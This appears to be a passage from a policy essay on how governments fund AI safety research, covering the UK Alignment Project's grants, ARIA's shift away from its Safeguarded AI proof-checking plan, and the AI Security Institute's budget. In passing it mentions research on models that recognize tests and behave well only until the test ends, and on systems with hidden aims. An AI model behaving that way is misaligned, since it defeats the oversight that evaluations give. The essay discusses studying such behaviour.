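The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team could spend four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the proposals, and 60 teams won. About 7.5% of applicants succeeded, compared with 2.3% for the EU's 2024 topic on explainable and robust AI. The published timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the first-stage results, which meant assessing more than 100 applications a day. At that pace, reviewers could easily have rejected an unusual idea that takes time to understand.

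The awards average £450,000. Six of them give some idea of the questions:

| Research question | Lead institutions |
|---|---|
| How can training produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk? | Stanford |
| Can a model tell when people are testing it? | ELLIS Institute, Tübingen |
| Can one part of an AI system check another part's ideas without having aims of its own? | LawZero |
| What rules, incentives and kinds of memory would make AI systems easier to control? | Yale and MIT |
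| What data do AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences? | Stanford |
| Can a more predictable training method steer models toward safer results? | Stanford |

No company or ministry is waiting for an answer to the first question. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a plan to develop a general mathematical model of how misalignment arises, and a DARPA program manager would struggle to set milestones for that. The question about testing is more practical, since a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test ends. The ELLIS Institute (2026) says the grant will pay five researchers to work on the project full time for two years.

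The Stanford project on training methods is closer to ordinary capability research. Its researchers will also examine whether a technical change makes training faster and improves performance. So even a separate safety budget may partly help make AI more capable.

Most projects should last between six months and two years, so there are few results yet. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), credits the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, the charity formerly called Open Philanthropy. Alignment midtraining aims to instill good behavior in a model partway through its training, before developers turn it into an assistant. OpenAI had published its own work on the method in March 2026, which means the Alignment Project paid outsiders to check a technique that a leading company was already exploring.

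### Safeguarded AI changes course

ARIA's program began with a more unusual idea. An AI system would have to prove that its plan was safe before anyone used it, in four steps:

1. People, later with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the part of the world where the system will act, such as a power grid.
2. They write a specification of what must and must not happen there.
3. An AI system designs a controller and produces a proof that the controller meets the specification in that model.
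4. A simple, trusted program checks the proof and acts as a gatekeeper, rejecting any controller that fails.

This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know the AI system's aims. A system with hidden aims could still design the controller, because the checker would verify only the proof. The weak point is the model of the world. If the model left out the fact that a heat wave can bring down power lines, the grid could fail even though the proof was valid.

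ARIA divided the work into tools for writing and checking such proofs, machine learning to make AI systems good at using those tools, and applications. It set aside £18 million for the machine-learning part, about 30% of the program's £59 million, and published a call for it in April 2025. Later that year it cancelled that part, shortly before applications for the second phase closed.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the program's director, David Dalrymple, explains the decision. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. One of them, the chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" They called the chief executive, who agreed.

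ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, revised in May 2026, gives a second reason for the change. Countries now seemed less likely to agree in time on using a gatekeeper, so ARIA turned to making society more resilient. It wants groups of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, starting with cybersecurity. In the interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a mathematically proven secure firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

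ARIA was probably right to drop the machine-learning work. It would otherwise have spent £18 million on abilities that AI companies were about to supply, and a funder with more committees might have gone ahead. But the program also moved toward questions whose answers someone could use soon, although no one had told ARIA to promote AI. Dalrymple wanted results sooner and expected faster feedback from work on software. The new plan is also still connected to AI development, since ARIA will release the tools as open source and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use them to train the next generation of models in formal reasoning.

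The results so far are mostly theoretical. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least eighteen theory projects, eleven active and seven closed. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages that people and AI systems will use for models, specifications and proofs. The main practical test has not happened yet, because ARIA is still taking proposals for the cybersecurity work.

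### Hidden aims and evidence against deployment

If separation by itself made room for questions without a near-term user, such questions should turn up in most separate budgets and few bundled ones. The pattern is less tidy than that:

| Program | How safety is funded | Work on deception or hidden aims |
|---|---|---|
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 awards | Separate budget | In none of 11 summaries |
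| Safeguarded AI, theory projects | Separate budget | In none of 18 titles |
| Alignment Project | Separate budget | In at least 3 of 60 awards |
| India's Safe and Trusted AI | Reserved money in a promotion plan | In none of 8 titles |
| EU projects on trustworthy AI, presented June 2026 | Bundled | In none of 6 descriptions |
| AI Forge | Bundled | In several challenges, but no awards announced |

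Titles and summaries may not reveal all relevant work, and ARIA's original plan dealt with hidden aims by making them harmless. Even so, the Alignment Project stands out more for seeking research on systems that attempt dangerous actions than for having its own budget. The NSF wrote its call in early 2023, when far fewer researchers studied such systems. AI Forge shows that officials can request this research in a promotion program too, but we don't yet know whether they will fund the teams that pursue it.

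A separate budget probably matters more once reviewers start judging proposals. A mathematical theory of misalignment could win funding from the Alignment Project because reviewers had no reason to ask whether it would help the Navy use more AI. They did ask whether someone could act on the results, but a theorist can answer that other researchers could.

Separate budgets don't seem to have done much for research that could produce evidence against deployment. None of the six awards in the earlier table aims to find out whether a class of systems is too dangerous to use. The AI Security Institute does look for dangerous abilities in its own tests, and its *Grants* tells applicants to the smaller Challenge Fund that the institute could use their research in model testing and policy advice. The EU's AI Office buys such research to help it enforce the law. So this kind of research appears where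 an official has to make a decision about particular models, and a separate grant budget doesn't give any official that job.

### Money, access and a change of name

The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is a lot for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. But the Alignment Project's money has to support projects lasting up to two years, and the NSF's computing directorate alone may have spent as much on trustworthy AI in a single year.

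The Alignment Project may also not fund another round soon. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August the AI Security Institute had posted a notice on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had hired a student with a first-round grant would have had to look elsewhere for further funding.

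In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute itself, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The announcement mentions testing, research and technical standards, but no grants. A safety body with a secure budget can still spend the money on its own staff rather than on grants.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think the institute should avoid becoming a research funder because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and could be overstretched. The concern is reasonable, since the Alignment Project offered each of 101 shortlisted teams a sponsor for four weeks. But few other funders have staff who can help a mathematician or an economist turn an idea into useful alignment research, and without that help the fund might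 have attracted the same teams as other funders.

The British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, whereas the NRC has a legal right to use other agencies' laboratories. The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of the companies and of the American government. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access only after 17 days.

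One of their remedies would make the institute less separate. They want it to help Britain's AI assurance industry grow by setting requirements for suppliers and maintaining shared testing software. This could improve testing, but it would give a safety body a reason to care how well British testing firms do. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate.

The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). At first, its grants seemed to reflect the new name. The Challenge Fund, which opened on March 5, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to get around models' safeguards.

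Less than five months later, though, the institute opened the Alignment Project, with a much larger budget and a focus on misaligned systems. It also went ahead with an earlier plan for twenty small grants, worth about £4 million, on the risks of using AI in settings such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. The new vocabulary did appear in the Alignment Project's goals, which refer to "risks to our collective security". Relabeling seems to have done little harm here and may have helped protect the research. The grants can't show whether the institute's internal work changed in the same way.

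### Separate from whom?

Both British bodies answer to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also supposed to use technology to produce economic growth. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the department, so it has less formal independence than the NRC. ARIA is more independent, but the department sponsors it.

Ministers defend the research as a way to increase AI adoption. When the first alignment grants were announced, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackles it "head-on". The October package listed the £120 million among measures that would give investors confidence and help drive adoption.

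These arguments influence how much money there is, but they aren't among the criteria that reviewers apply. At AI Forge, by contrast, officials expect each project to serve adoption. The British programs are still vulnerable to a change of opinion, because if ministers decided that people already trusted AI enough, much of the programs' public case for alignment research would disappear, even if researchers had learned little about hidden aims.

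### Safeguards inside a promotion program

Most governments will probably keep funding some safety research through promotion programs, so it matters how much of the benefit of a separate fund they can get without creating one. As the table shows, two safeguards considerably change the results of the five-proposal example. Officials can either reserve one grant for the proposal that reduces risk most, or let safety experts veto proposal E, which presents higher accuracy as reliability.

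| Total risk reduction | Two grants | Three grants | Four grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled, no safeguard | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Bundled, one grant reserved | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| Bundled, veto on E | 9 | 18 | 26 |
| Separate budget | 17 | 22 | 26 |

A set-aside addresses the risk that safety loses out whenever money is short. Cutting the program from four grants to three lowers the total by 9 points without a set-aside and by only 1 point with one. The genome project is the main precedent, and its scholars received their money every year. But it reserved at most 5% of its budget, and at that rate a set-aside pays for one grant only if the program is large enough to fund twenty equal grants.

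A veto is meant to block projects that contribute nothing to safety or add to the danger. If the veto removes E, C gets the third grant and D the fourth. The closest precedent is ethics review in Horizon Europe, but the experts who do it don't judge whether a claim about safety is true. Officials in a program meant to advance AI could fairly object that their job is to fund higher accuracy. A narrower veto, over which projects may count as safety research, would be easier to defend.

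A separate review panel addresses the problem of reviewers misjudging safety. In the earlier example, safety specialists might have recognized that E's claim to reliability was exaggerated, and A would then have kept its grant. C would still have lost, because the program's weights would be the same.

The Alignment Project's panel guards against a different bias, which is that sponsors might favor proposals they helped write. In a small field, it is hard to avoid ties between a fund and its applicants. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is on the fund's advisory board and founded LawZero, one of the winners. The advisers guide the fund's general direction, while expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the proposals.

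Outside co-funding makes up for a small budget and can bring in questions that the government cares less about. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the NSF's safety program, and OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project would cover about twelve average grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outsiders should pursue ideas that fit no company's plans. OpenAI says its money paid for projects that had already passed review and did not influence the selection. The Alignment Project's rules allow funders more influence than that, since each may score applications by its own criteria. Researchers who hope for another grant may also hesitate to publish something embarrassing about a funder's model.

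Co-funding can also split costs between countries. According to Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, the research program of Canada's own safety institute is funding projects by Amii's researchers. The two governments could therefore share the cost of finding and judging proposals.

Relabeling would be easier to detect if coders who don't work for the program read each funded proposal, classified it under written rules and published the result. GAO did something similar for nanotechnology, but only years after officials had made the grants, and they ignored its advice on reporting. Coders would need the full proposals, because the NIH's experience shows how much a category can shrink when researchers change the wording of their summaries. Programs with a set-aside need this check most, because officials who must spend 5% on safety have a good reason to label projects they already wanted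 to fund as safety research.
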